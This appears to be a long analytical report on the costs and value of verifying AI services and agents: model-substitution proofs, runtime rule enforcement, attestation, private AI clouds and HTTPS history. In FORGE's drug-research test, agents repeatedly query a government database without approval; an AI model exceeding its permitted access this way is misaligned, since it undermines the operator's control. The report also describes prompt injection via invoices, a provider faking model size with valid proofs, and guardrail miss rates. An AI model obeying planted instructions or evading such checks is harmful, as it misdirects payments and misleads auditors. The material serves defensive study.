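The provider first commits to a full-precision version of its model. With every answer, it commits to a record of the choices the model made. This record takes about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor identifies itself and asks for a proof. By then the provider has committed to its record and can't replace it.

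GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and one changed token can alter everything after it, so the proof cannot simply show that a second run gives the same answer. IMMACULATE instead feeds the reference model the tokens that the provider sent. At each step, it converts both models' logits, the scores they give to every possible next token, into probabilities and measures how far apart these are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It flags an answer if this distance exceeds a threshold at too many steps.

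With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of steps when the provider was honest, 1.7% when it used an 8-bit copy, and 11% when it used the much smaller Llama 3 8B instead. Across four models and three sets of questions, the test flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies and 42% to 99% of answers from smaller models. Guo and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. They extrapolated this rate from the tail of the distribution because their tests, which produced no false alarms, covered only a few thousand requests, too few to measure such a low rate.

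Keeping the records reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but only audited requests need one. The prototype needs no confidential GPU, but it ran these checks in an Intel TDX machine, so it still relies on a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the machine but would take more computation. The experiments did not include overstated token counts. Guo and colleagues argue that padding the count amounts to running a different model with dummy steps, which the same proof would expose.

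### How many audits are enough

Let α be the share of requests on which the provider cheats, and d the probability that the test flags a dishonest answer. One audit catches the provider with probability αd, so the provider escapes N audits with probability (1 − αd)^N. To keep that chance at or below η, the auditor needs

N = ln η / ln(1 − αd)

Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of dishonest answers. Each random audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, so catching it with 95% confidence takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000, audits. If the provider cheats by swapping in a smaller model and the test detects 42% of those answers, 70 audits are enough. But if only one payment in a million is diverted, even a perfect test would need about 3 million audits.

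The formula treats a single flag as proof of cheating. With 3,000 audits a day and one false alarm per 100,000 audits, an honest provider would face a false accusation on about 11 days a year. Guo and colleagues therefore allow three flags a day and reject the provider at the fourth. This makes false accusations very rare, but the same 3,000 audits catch the cheating provider on only about a third of days. At that rate, a provider that cheats every day for a month would almost certainly be caught. Catching it on 95% of days would take about 7,750 audits a day.

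The number of audits does not depend on how many requests a provider serves, which favours large providers. If each proof takes 400 times as much work as an ordinary answer, 3,000 proofs take as much machine time as 1.2 million answers. Assuming the machines cost the same per hour, this adds about 0.1% to the costs of a provider serving a billion requests a day, but more than doubles the costs of one serving a million.

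### Running the request again

An auditor with its own copy of the model can check an answer by running the request again, without needing a proof from the provider. This takes about as much computation as the original answer. DiFR is a method for doing this despite rounding differences. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, a number that determines how the model picks among likely tokens. If the provider is honest, almost all of its tokens match the auditor's. Frequent mismatches suggest that the provider ran a different model or a quantised copy.

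Bit-exact re-execution is stricter, because both runs must produce identical numbers. Any difference is evidence of a fault or of cheating, so the auditor needs no statistical threshold. If the audit detects every dishonest answer it checks, d is 1, and catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests takes 29 checks instead of 3,000. Xia and colleagues list exact agreement across different hardware as an open problem and cite work on it by Cankaya and others.

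Both methods require the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the requirement is easy to meet when a provider or routing service sells access to one. A company that keeps its model secret would have to give the auditor its weights, which IMMACULATE makes unnecessary.

### Penalties and the auditor's pay

Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

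P·F > G

where P is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain over the same period. Suppose a provider answers 10 million requests a day and saves a tenth of a cent on each one it hands to a quantised copy. Cheating on 10% of them earns it $1,000 a day. If the audits catch it on 30% of days, the penalty has to exceed about $3,300. Refunding the day's $1,000 would not be enough, because the provider would keep the money on every day it escaped. Losing a large customer probably would be.

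A provider could lower its risk of being caught by cheating less often. If it swaps 1% of requests, it earns $100 a day, but the chance of four flags in one day falls to about 1 in 3,800. The penalty would then have to exceed $370,000 to deter it. The auditor can detect this kind of cheating by adding up flags over a month, since an honest provider would get about one and the cheating provider about ten.

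IMMACULATE assumes an honest auditor but does not propose who should pay for one. If auditing costs $300 a day, another invented figure, the bill is about $110,000 a year. A bookkeeping firm that makes a million payments a year and funds the audits alone would pay about 11 cents per payment. If a thousand such firms split the bill, each would pay about a hundredth of a cent per payment. But every customer benefits from the audits whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others. The provider could pay instead, but it might then choose a lenient auditor, as Anderson observed vendors doing under the Common Criteria.

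A routing service that customers trust could charge a small fee on each request and hire an auditor for all of them. The state could also pay for audits, but Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the computing thresholds in European, American and British AI policy apply to training and impose no duties on inference, the running of a finished model.

Charging by the character instead of the token could remove some of the temptation to overcharge, even without an audit. Guo and colleagues cite this proposal by Velasco and colleagues. Customers can count characters themselves, but only in text they can see, so hidden reasoning would still need a check.

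### What the declared size of a model proves

Customers often take a model's parameter count as a sign of its quality, and providers may price the model accordingly. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider with secret weights can declare a large model and supply valid proofs while doing only as much computation as a much smaller one needs. The proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, but not that those weights are as capable as their number suggests. If the weights are open, the customer can compare the commitment with the published weights. If they are secret, the bookkeeping firm would do better to test how accurately the committed model reads invoices, then use proofs or audits to check that later answers come from the same model.

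## Checking each action an agent takes

Even the right model can make a bad payment if it misreads an invoice or follows an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in one. Runtime enforcement, which operates outside the model, guards against both by deciding which attempted payments reach the bank.

### From proposal to receipt

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called FORGE. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has read an invoice and asks its payment tool to send $3,800 to a supplier. FORGE suspends the request and collects facts about it: the payment details, the identity and role of the person the agent is working for, and every earlier message or document that may have influenced the request. FORGE can trace those influences because it builds a graph while the agent works, linking each event to the earlier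 events that contributed to it.

A policy engine then applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. Evaluation always finishes, and the same facts always give the same answer. One of FORGE's rules blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted document and confidential data. A bookkeeping firm could write a similar rule to block a payment if the account number came from an invoice and differs from the one on file, or if the client has not signed a mandate for the payment. If any rule denies the payment, FORGE blocks it and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else. If at least one rule allows the payment and none denies it, the payment goes ahead. If no rule applies, FORGE follows the firm's default setting.

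FORGE keeps its history mainly to inform later decisions. *Proof of Execution*, by Rhodes and Kang, describes a design that also produces evidence for others. A gateway signs its decision to allow or deny the payment. Another component, the only one whose credentials can move money, sends a description of the payment to a recorder and must wait for a signed acknowledgement before paying. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so altering or deleting an old record breaks the chain. An auditor can later confirm that every recorded payment refers to a signed permission that covers it, and that none followed a refusal.

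### What a decision costs

With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Palumbo and colleagues also timed whole tasks on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline and an online shop. Averaged over three models, FORGE raised the time for an airline task from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds and the charge for using the models from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Shop tasks took no longer and cost 2% more. These averages fit the paper's summary of increases under 7% for time and under 4% for money, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took 8% longer on airline tasks, and GPT-5.2 cost 6% more on shop tasks.

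Other jobs slowed down more. Summarising a document and emailing the result took 5.3 seconds without FORGE and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it, depending on the policy. For a team of agents researching drug side effects, the time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. FORGE's decisions take less than a millisecond, so they can't account for delays of several seconds. Much of the extra time comes from blocked requests, because the agent has to call the model again to work out what to do instead. The drug research agents kept querying a government database without approval, and each block forced them to request approval and try again. An agent that rarely breaks a rule should be delayed much less.

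Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on a single machine, where checking and recording added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. That added 66% to a single tool call that normally took 4.1 milliseconds, and 4.4% to a batch of 50 parallel calls that took 61.2 milliseconds. Neither percentage is a good guide to the overhead for an agent, because the baseline must cover only the tool. No large language model answers in 4.1 milliseconds. If the bookkeeping agent spends a minute on each invoice, 2.7 milliseconds is less than 0.005% of that time.

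The way engineers connect a check to an agent can add more delay than the check itself. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, report that a product from their company, Pheo, takes a median of 67.6 milliseconds per call. Almost all of that time is spent starting a new program for each call, and the classification takes less than about a millisecond.

These delays cost very little. At 2.7 milliseconds per payment, a million payments would add 45 minutes of machine time, which costs about 14 cents on a server priced at $0.192 an hour. Storage is cheap too. An eight-step record compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, so a million records would fill about a gigabyte, although keeping the documents needed to replay each decision could multiply that by 10 to 100.

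### Proving to outsiders that the check ran

Enforcing a rule protects the firm's money whether or not anyone else knows about it. Proof that the rule was enforced matters to the bank and the client, who can't see inside the firm's systems. Rhodes and Kang's figures roughly separate the time spent on enforcement from the time spent on proof. The decision took 1.1 milliseconds, and preparing and sealing the record took the other 1.6. But if the firm holds the recorder's signing key, the record is still a self-report.

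Several receipt schemes share the weakness that the signer is on the operator's side. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software around the model runs each tool and signs the receipt. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But the firm has the key, and outsiders can't check the signature without it, because the scheme uses a shared-key method called HMAC. Taneja and Weber's product also relies on an HMAC key that the operator holds. Figuera reviews other products that use public-key signatures, which anyone can check, but the operator's side still does the signing. One of them, Pipelock, planned a version signed by an independent third party, but had not shipped it when Figuera wrote in June 2026.

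Hardware makes the proof harder to fake but adds more overhead. Jin and colleagues ran an agent and its guardrail inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The TEE also slowed the guardrail and the agent's replies by 25 to 38%. Those percentages are rough because reply times varied widely. In one test, replies inside the TEE averaged 2.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. The models ran on outside services, so these figures exclude the overhead of a confidential GPU.

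The machine with the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 that Jin and colleagues give for an ordinary one. But it also has 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1 gigabyte for the ordinary machine. They needed the larger size because the TEE has to hold the guardrail, an operating system and all the supporting software in memory. A firm whose agent already needs a machine that big would pay little of this increase.

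A firm that does have to move up from the small machine pays about $133 more a month. That works out to 13 cents per response for 1,000 responses a month, or 0.13 cents for 100,000. One machine could handle 100,000 responses, since at about 3.4 seconds each they would occupy it for only an eighth of the month.

A bookkeeping firm that considers only its own losses would therefore buy the enforcement but not the proof. It would add the proof if a bank, client or insurer demanded it or paid for it.

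### Writing and maintaining the rules

Labour costs far more than computing. FORGE needed several dozen rules for the airline and several dozen more for the shop. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 24 and 33 rules for the same two businesses and 41 for a third benchmark, and each set took a few hours to write. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers compared them with the written policy clause by clause, but they still found wrong and missing rules when they audited their results. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), controlling 24 kinds of action meant classifying 149 input fields and running 141 tests.

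AI can do much of the drafting. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent translated 607 policies from software projects into enforceable rules for 2.8 cents each, or about $17 in total. The paper estimates that an engineer would cost about $11 per rule, or nearly $6,700 in total. But the 2.8 cents covers only the translation. Two more AI agents then checked every rule, and people reviewed 100 of them.

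Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells something similar. Its gateway checks an agent's tool calls against policies that customers can write in ordinary language and software converts into Cedar, a formal policy language, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything by default, according to AWS's security blog, so a firm has to write rules for every kind of action it wants to permit. Palumbo and colleagues warn that automatic translation comes with no guarantee and can leave out a clause or add one. If the translated policy omits a client's $25,000 limit, the system will not enforce that limit.

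Rules set before an agent starts work can be reliable, but they go out of date as the agent gains new tools. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 11 of 14 policy layers in production systems were static in this way. It also found that rules written by end users usually become instructions that the model may or may not follow. Stricter enforcement requires a developer or an administrator, and a small bookkeeping firm may have neither.

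Suppose the firm has 200 clients and spends an hour a year updating each one's limits, approvers and supplier list. At $100 an hour, that costs $20,000 a year, or 2 cents for each of its million payments. A software company could write general rules once for many firms, such as a rule against paying the same invoice twice. But each new client adds client-specific work, so scale does less to reduce the cost of that work per payment.

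### Legitimate work that the rules block

AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on it using GPT-4o, which is an old model, and a simple defence that keeps repeating the user's original request. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time without FORGE and 0.9% with it. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 62.5% of tasks with FORGE, compared with 83.7% without it. Under a stricter policy, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text, it completed 33.2%.

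Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a person must finish each task the agent fails to complete, at a cost of $2 per task. If one invoice in 100 contains an attack, FORGE's less strict policy pays for itself once a successful attack costs more than about $320. If only one in 100,000 does, the threshold is about $320,000. A firm that sends $10,000 payments should accept the policy in the first case and look for narrower rules in the second.

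Rules can differ greatly in quality. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, audited simple checks, which they call gates, on the τ²-bench airline tasks. A gate that blocked ineligible cancellations was right all 161 times it stopped an agent. A gate that checked baggage changes was wrong 40 times out of 42. Both gates are deterministic, so the baggage gate would repeat the same mistakes. A firm would need to audit each of its rules this way before relying on it.

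### When enforcement pays for itself

Blocking a bad action can also help an agent finish its task correctly. The airline software in τ²-bench carries out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the airline's policy. When Reddy and colleagues tested a cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of its failures left the wrong data in the system without producing an error message. A gate turns such a mistake into a refusal with a reason, and the agent can then look for a permitted solution. Adding four gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. With the gates, the newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test or try the gates on new tasks.

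FORGE raised average success on the airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini's score fell by 1.5 points. On the shop tasks, FORGE raised average success by only about one point, and Reddy and colleagues' gates did not raise it at all. The shop's software already refuses many forbidden requests, so an extra check adds little. A bank that accepts any correctly formatted payment is more like the airline, where the extra check helped more.

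He and colleagues' system, Soteria, goes further. The agent has to write a plan, and Soteria tries to verify it against the rules before the agent acts. A monitor then checks each action as well. The extra planning uses more model calls. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting a task as successful only if the agent broke none of the rules:

| Benchmark | Cost per task, without and with Soteria | Success rate, without and with | Cost per successful task, without and with |
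|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32, $0.80 | 52%, 88% | $0.61, $0.90 |
| Shop | $0.37, $0.64 | 47%, 90% | $0.80, $0.71 |
| Toolathlon (long jobs with files and other software) | $0.97, $0.43 | 12%, 19% | $8.38, $2.32 |

On the airline tasks, each additional success cost about $1.33 in model charges, less than paying a person $2 to do the job. The scoring favours Soteria, though, because it counts violations of the same rules that Soteria enforces. When violations are not counted, Opus completed 30% of the Toolathlon tasks without Soteria and 19% with it.

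The monitor alone is better value than the whole system. He and colleagues added it to a version that already had verified plans and tested the result on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, success rose from 50% to 60%, and the cost per task fell from 14.9 to 12.5 cents. With Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 38% to 62%, and the cost per task rose from 12.0 to 13.4 cents. Stopping a mistake early can save the agent a long and expensive recovery. A deployer with results like these would have a reason to adopt enforcement even if customers and regulators had no interest in it.

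### What the proof is worth

A rule about payment limits can be exact, but a guardrail that judges the meaning of a message makes mistakes. Jin and colleagues' guardrail flagged 54% of unsafe messages (its recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, where a perfect filter scores 1. For every 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail would miss 46 and wrongly flag about 38 harmless ones. The agent's replies to the 46 it missed could all carry valid attestations, so Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

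The guardrail's errors also limit what a customer should pay for the proof. Suppose one message in 1,000 is unsafe, and each unsafe message that gets through costs the customer $100. A guardrail that stops 54% of unsafe messages saves an average of 5.4 cents per message. The proof only assures the customer that the guardrail ran. If the customer already thinks there is a 90% chance that it did, the proof is worth a tenth of the saving, or about half a cent per message. That would pay for the larger machine at 100,000 responses a month, when it costs 0.13 cents per response, but not at 1,000, when it costs 13 cents. Even if the customer thought there was a 50% chance that the seller skipped the guardrail, the proof would be worth only 2.7 cents, which is still too little to pay for the machine at 1,000 responses a month.

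## Private AI clouds: sellers that already offer verification

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a group of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. A server has to prove which software it runs before a device will send it anything. Apple can spread the cost over everyone who buys its devices, whereas a bookkeeping firm that handles 1,000 messages a month can't justify a special machine to prove that its guardrail ran. Google, Meta and several smaller companies now offer services similar to PCC. Most of these companies sell privacy, using verification to assure users that the operator cannot read their requests. The evidence shows little about whether an agent followed its instructions.

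### What an iPhone checks before it sends data

When someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email, the phone may pass the job to PCC. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone first receives a list of available servers, each with a certificate for the keys in its security chip and an attestation with the fingerprints of its software. The phone compares those fingerprints with a public log of Apple's releases, then encrypts the request so that only matching servers can read it. A server deletes the request once it has answered. It has no remote login or general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers should be unable to read the email, even while they repair a fault.

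These checks would protect users less if Apple could steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. The phone therefore connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. It also attaches a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Only a few servers can decrypt any one request, so an attacker who controlled one server would see a small portion of the traffic and could not choose which users it came from.

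The log is append-only, so Apple can add a release but cannot remove one without detection. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if it has issued an update. A phone may therefore rely on a release for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. If that release secretly copied emails, the log would not prevent this, but Apple could not show researchers a clean version in its place afterwards.

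Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how researchers can download each release, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and read the source code of some key components. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any permissions, up to $250,000 for access to a user's request outside the protected area, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Unlike an evaluator that the vendor chooses and pays, a bounty hunter earns nothing by being lenient, although Apple still decides which reports deserve payment. Apple also uses a conventional auditor, and its *SOC 3* (2026) contains Ernst & Young's assurance report on the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers, covering the year to April 2026.

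PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding requests, including those where a model uses tools as an agent, would run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs in Google's data centres. Apple doesn't own that hardware, so it added safeguards. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation has to trace back to at least two independent vendors, so a flaw at one chip maker should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system.

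Outsiders can also inspect the host software, which customers had to take on trust when Yin and Wang tested a B300 server. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the software as an open-source stack that Google and Apple built together. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the first users of the Google servers did not have all of them.

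### Who pays Apple's costs

Apple doesn't bill anyone for verification. It pays for the servers and the bounties, and presumably recovers the money from device and subscription sales. Developers of apps with fewer than 2 million downloads can use the server model without paying per token. Each user has a daily limit but can raise it by upgrading iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, according to Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*.

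MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported on 9 September that Apple had confirmed daily limits for its new assistant, Siri AI, with more access to be offered later for a fee. Heavy users will therefore pay something, but the fee buys more requests. Apple offers no cheaper tier without verification, so nobody can tell from its prices what customers would pay for verification alone.

Bundling verification with a phone avoids two of the obstacles to selling it. The phone's owner doesn't have to judge whether a security claim is true, because the phone checks the attestation and researchers check the software. Owners also can't leave the cost to one another, because they all pay it in the price of the phone. But bundling only works for a company that has a profitable product to sell with the verification, and a bookkeeping firm's software supplier may not have one.

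### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google launched its version in November 2025. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) describes a protected cloud that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Its first uses were suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones. According to Google's technical brief, only attested software can run on these machines, and administrators cannot access it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system before launch and found that the timing of traffic through its relay could reveal who some users were. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of the system's many users obscures any one person's, according to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

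By September 2026 Google had moved closer to Apple's approach. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company had published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Google also planned to let Private AI Compute remember earlier conversations, which the service had until then erased after each task. Google's servers would store the memories in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys.

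Google still depends on AMD's chips. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google had paired its first TPU for confidential inference with AMD processors. TechRadar thinks this is probably because Google's audited confidential software doesn't run on Axion.

Meta needed something similar for WhatsApp. The app encrypts messages between users' phones so that Meta's servers cannot read them, but an AI model has to read a conversation to summarise it. Meta's Private Processing system runs the model in TEEs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, and *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes its use as optional. The app compares the server's fingerprints with a log that a separate company, Cloudflare, currently holds, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Meta would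 need Cloudflare's help to rewrite the log.

An audit before launch found several flaws that would have compromised WhatsApp's privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) traces such flaws to inputs that the attestation doesn't measure and the software doesn't check. Attestation alone would not have revealed them to users, so somebody has to pay for expert review as well as the hardware. Meta has kept revising the design and issued the third version of its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in October 2026.

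Anthropic has published only a design. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out principles and security risks for running models this way. According to Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, the aims are to protect users' data and the model's weights.

Phala's price page for Claude Opus 4.8, *Anthropic* (2026), lists the model at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with an attestation from Intel TDX but no named GPU. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so the attestation probably covers only Phala's own gateway, which passes requests on, and not the machines that run Claude. A buyer who sees "attestation" beside the model's name could easily assume it covers those machines too, so the lemons problem can return in the market that was supposed to solve it.

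### What businesses pay

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, provides the clearest price comparison. In September 2026 it added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of the service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, quotes a Cohere director who said the confidential version costs the same as the standard one "as of today". Tuned software loses only a few per cent of its speed in confidential mode, so Cohere could probably absorb the cost. If customers rent a fixed amount of hardware, though, they get slightly fewer answers for the same rent.

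Kerner attributes the interest in such products to fear about the data AI companies keep. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models. A company that can afford the staff and machines can run a model in-house instead of paying for verification, which limits what sellers can charge.

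Small sellers can offer verification too. One, sol pbc, makes a journal app that uses an AI model to organise what people write. The model can run on the user's own computer, but owners of older machines can pay sol pbc to run it on confidential hardware rented from Azure. jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing* that the app checks signed evidence about the AMD processor, the software the machine loaded and the NVIDIA GPU. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The company builds the list of approved fingerprints into its open-source app, so it can't change the list without visibly releasing a new version to everyone.

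Users of sol pbc pay because their own computers are too slow. Verification only makes the service acceptable to people who would not otherwise send a diary to someone else's computer. The designs and some prices that these companies have published are better evidence of what sellers will supply than of how much buyers would pay for it.

### Owners who want their weights protected

Some of the demand for verification comes from model owners. A hospital may refuse to send patient records to an AI company, and the AI company may refuse to put its model on the hospital's machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a customer who receives weights that cost millions of dollars to train could copy them and stop paying. The company, which employs Asad and Grunseid, sells a way to prevent this. The model's owner delivers the weights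 encrypted, and the key goes only to a TEE that can prove it runs the approved software. The owner is then the relying party, and it doesn't have to trust the customer who operates the machines.

An open format for such arrangements appeared in September 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the fingerprints of the software that may load them. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it. When the hospital starts its server, the custodian's key service sends a random, single-use challenge. The server returns an attestation that includes the challenge and a temporary public key. If the attestation satisfies the manifest, the service encrypts the model's key so that only that server can decrypt it. The server must renew its permission regularly, and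 must stop and erase the key if the permission lapses.

The format is at an early stage. In a demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key to approved software and withheld it from a modified version, but the test used synthetic attestations and no confidential hardware. An approved program could still leak the weights if it had a function that exports them.

The finances look better for private AI clouds than for the attested guardrail. Suppose a hospital runs a licensed model on eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, or about $210,000 a year. If confidential mode raises that cost by 5%, the hospital pays about $11,000 more a year. If the weights are worth $5 million to their owner, the protection pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of theft by about 0.2 percentage points. The hospital bears the extra cost while the owner gets the protection, but they already have a contract,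 so the owner can compensate the hospital with a lower licence fee.

A single system can protect both users' prompts and a model's weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts that this will make private clouds the default, because anyone trying to steal the weights would have to break the same protections that guard users' data.

### Whether demand will grow by itself

In *Technology Innovation Institute*, a Fortune commentary, Aaraj (2026), who heads the institute, argues that businesses will soon need more than privacy. She reasons that a chatbot's wrong answer can be harmless if someone notices it, but an agent that wrongly moves money does damage before anyone has looked. Having a person approve every action would cancel the labour savings that justified buying the agent. Auditors, regulators and trading partners can't confirm from a company's policies and logs that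 the approved model ran and stayed within its limits. Aaraj expects the strongest demand from banks, hospitals, governments, defence organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

She makes a good case that this evidence would be useful, but gives no figures for what anyone spends on it. Her example is a finance agent that updates supplier records and sends payments. A business using such an agent may well want to know what the agent did, but whether it would pay to prove this to a bank depends on what the bank offers in return.

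Catalini and colleagues make the argument in economic terms. In their model, the gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it widens because computing power and recorded knowledge keep growing, while people have limited time for checking. Agents can safely do only as much work as people can check. This would explain why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone".

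Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour takes two minutes to check each invoice, at a cost of $1. If the cost of running the agent falls from 50 cents to 5 cents per invoice, checking rises from two thirds of the total cost to 95%. Making checking cheaper would then be worth far more than improving the agent again. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect profits to move towards trustworthy data, cryptographic proof of origin and companies that insure the results of AI work.

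The model depends on several assumptions. Machines can eventually automate anything people can measure. Checking requires human experience, and the supply of experienced people may shrink as agents take over the junior work where people learn. AI can't reliably replace those people, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Firms also don't bear all the harm their unverified agents cause.

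The assumption about human checkers is too pessimistic for some tasks. FORGE, for example, needs people to write its rules but not to apply them. The assumption is more plausible for judging whether a payment was wise. Attestation doesn't help much with that, since the clerk still has to read the invoice even if the bank knows exactly which program processed it.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, verification becomes more valuable, but firms don't necessarily buy more of it, because a firm that bears only a small share of the losses it causes may skip checks that are worth their cost. They therefore call for liability rules that make firms bear more of the risk, and for governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good.

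The services on sale so far fit that prediction. Apple, Google, Meta, Cohere and sol pbc protect a user's data, and the user or the user's device relies on the evidence. Weight Custody Manifests protect a model, and the model's owner relies on the evidence. In both cases the party that checks would suffer the loss, and it can withhold its data or key until the check succeeds. A bank that receives a payment instruction from a bookkeeping agent has less reason to insist on a check, particularly if the client would bear the loss.

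Protecting privacy can also make it harder to prove what a service did. PCC deletes each request after answering it, but an auditor checking a January payment in March needs a record. A server could keep a signed hash of the payment instead of its contents, and the client could supply the contents later, but someone would have to build that into the service. Apple already runs agents on attested hardware, but its published guarantees cover the handling of users' data, not whether an agent chose the right action.

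The privacy market may still make proof of conduct cheaper. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla expect all Google Cloud customers to benefit from Google's work for Apple. A deployer that later wants to attest its payment checks could rent hardware and use software that phone buyers have already helped pay for. It would still have to write the rules and find a bank, client or insurer that cared about the proof.

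Governments have begun to fund research for relying parties of that kind. In November 2026 the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, through the Scaling Trust programme. CCTI gives the example of a manufacturer's agent trying to buy components from an unfamiliar supplier. The supplier's agent describes the supplier's production process, carbon emissions and finances, but the supporting records are confidential. CCTI wants to use attestation to tie such records to their sources, then use proofs to confirm the statements without revealing the records. Human auditors do this work now, and CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It hypothesises that agents with such proofs would reach agreements that people, or agents without the proofs, would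 not, but it has yet to test this.

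## HTTPS: how encrypted web connections became the default

Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Twenty years later, most web pages were still sent unencrypted. By about 2020, nearly all page loads in Google's Chrome used HTTPS, although visitors had never paid for it directly.

### What HTTPS proves

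When someone opens their bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the bank's domain. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to check that the applicant controls the domain. The browser verifies the signature and confirms that the server holds the matching private key. The two then agree on keys for encrypting everything they exchange, and the browser rejects any data altered on the way.

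The visitor therefore knows which domain is answering and that nobody on the network can read or change the traffic, although Felt, Barnes and colleagues note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that an eavesdropper may still see the site's name and the size of the messages. HTTPS does not show whether the site is honest, and attestation has the same limit. A fraudster who registers a name resembling the bank's, for example, can get a valid HTTPS certificate for it.

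### What it cost a website

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, and their most expensive products cost $1,999, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. The domain's owner also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain and configure the server. Installing the certificate alone often took administrators more than an hour. A 2013 survey cited in the paper found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and owners let about a fifth of certificates expire before renewing them.

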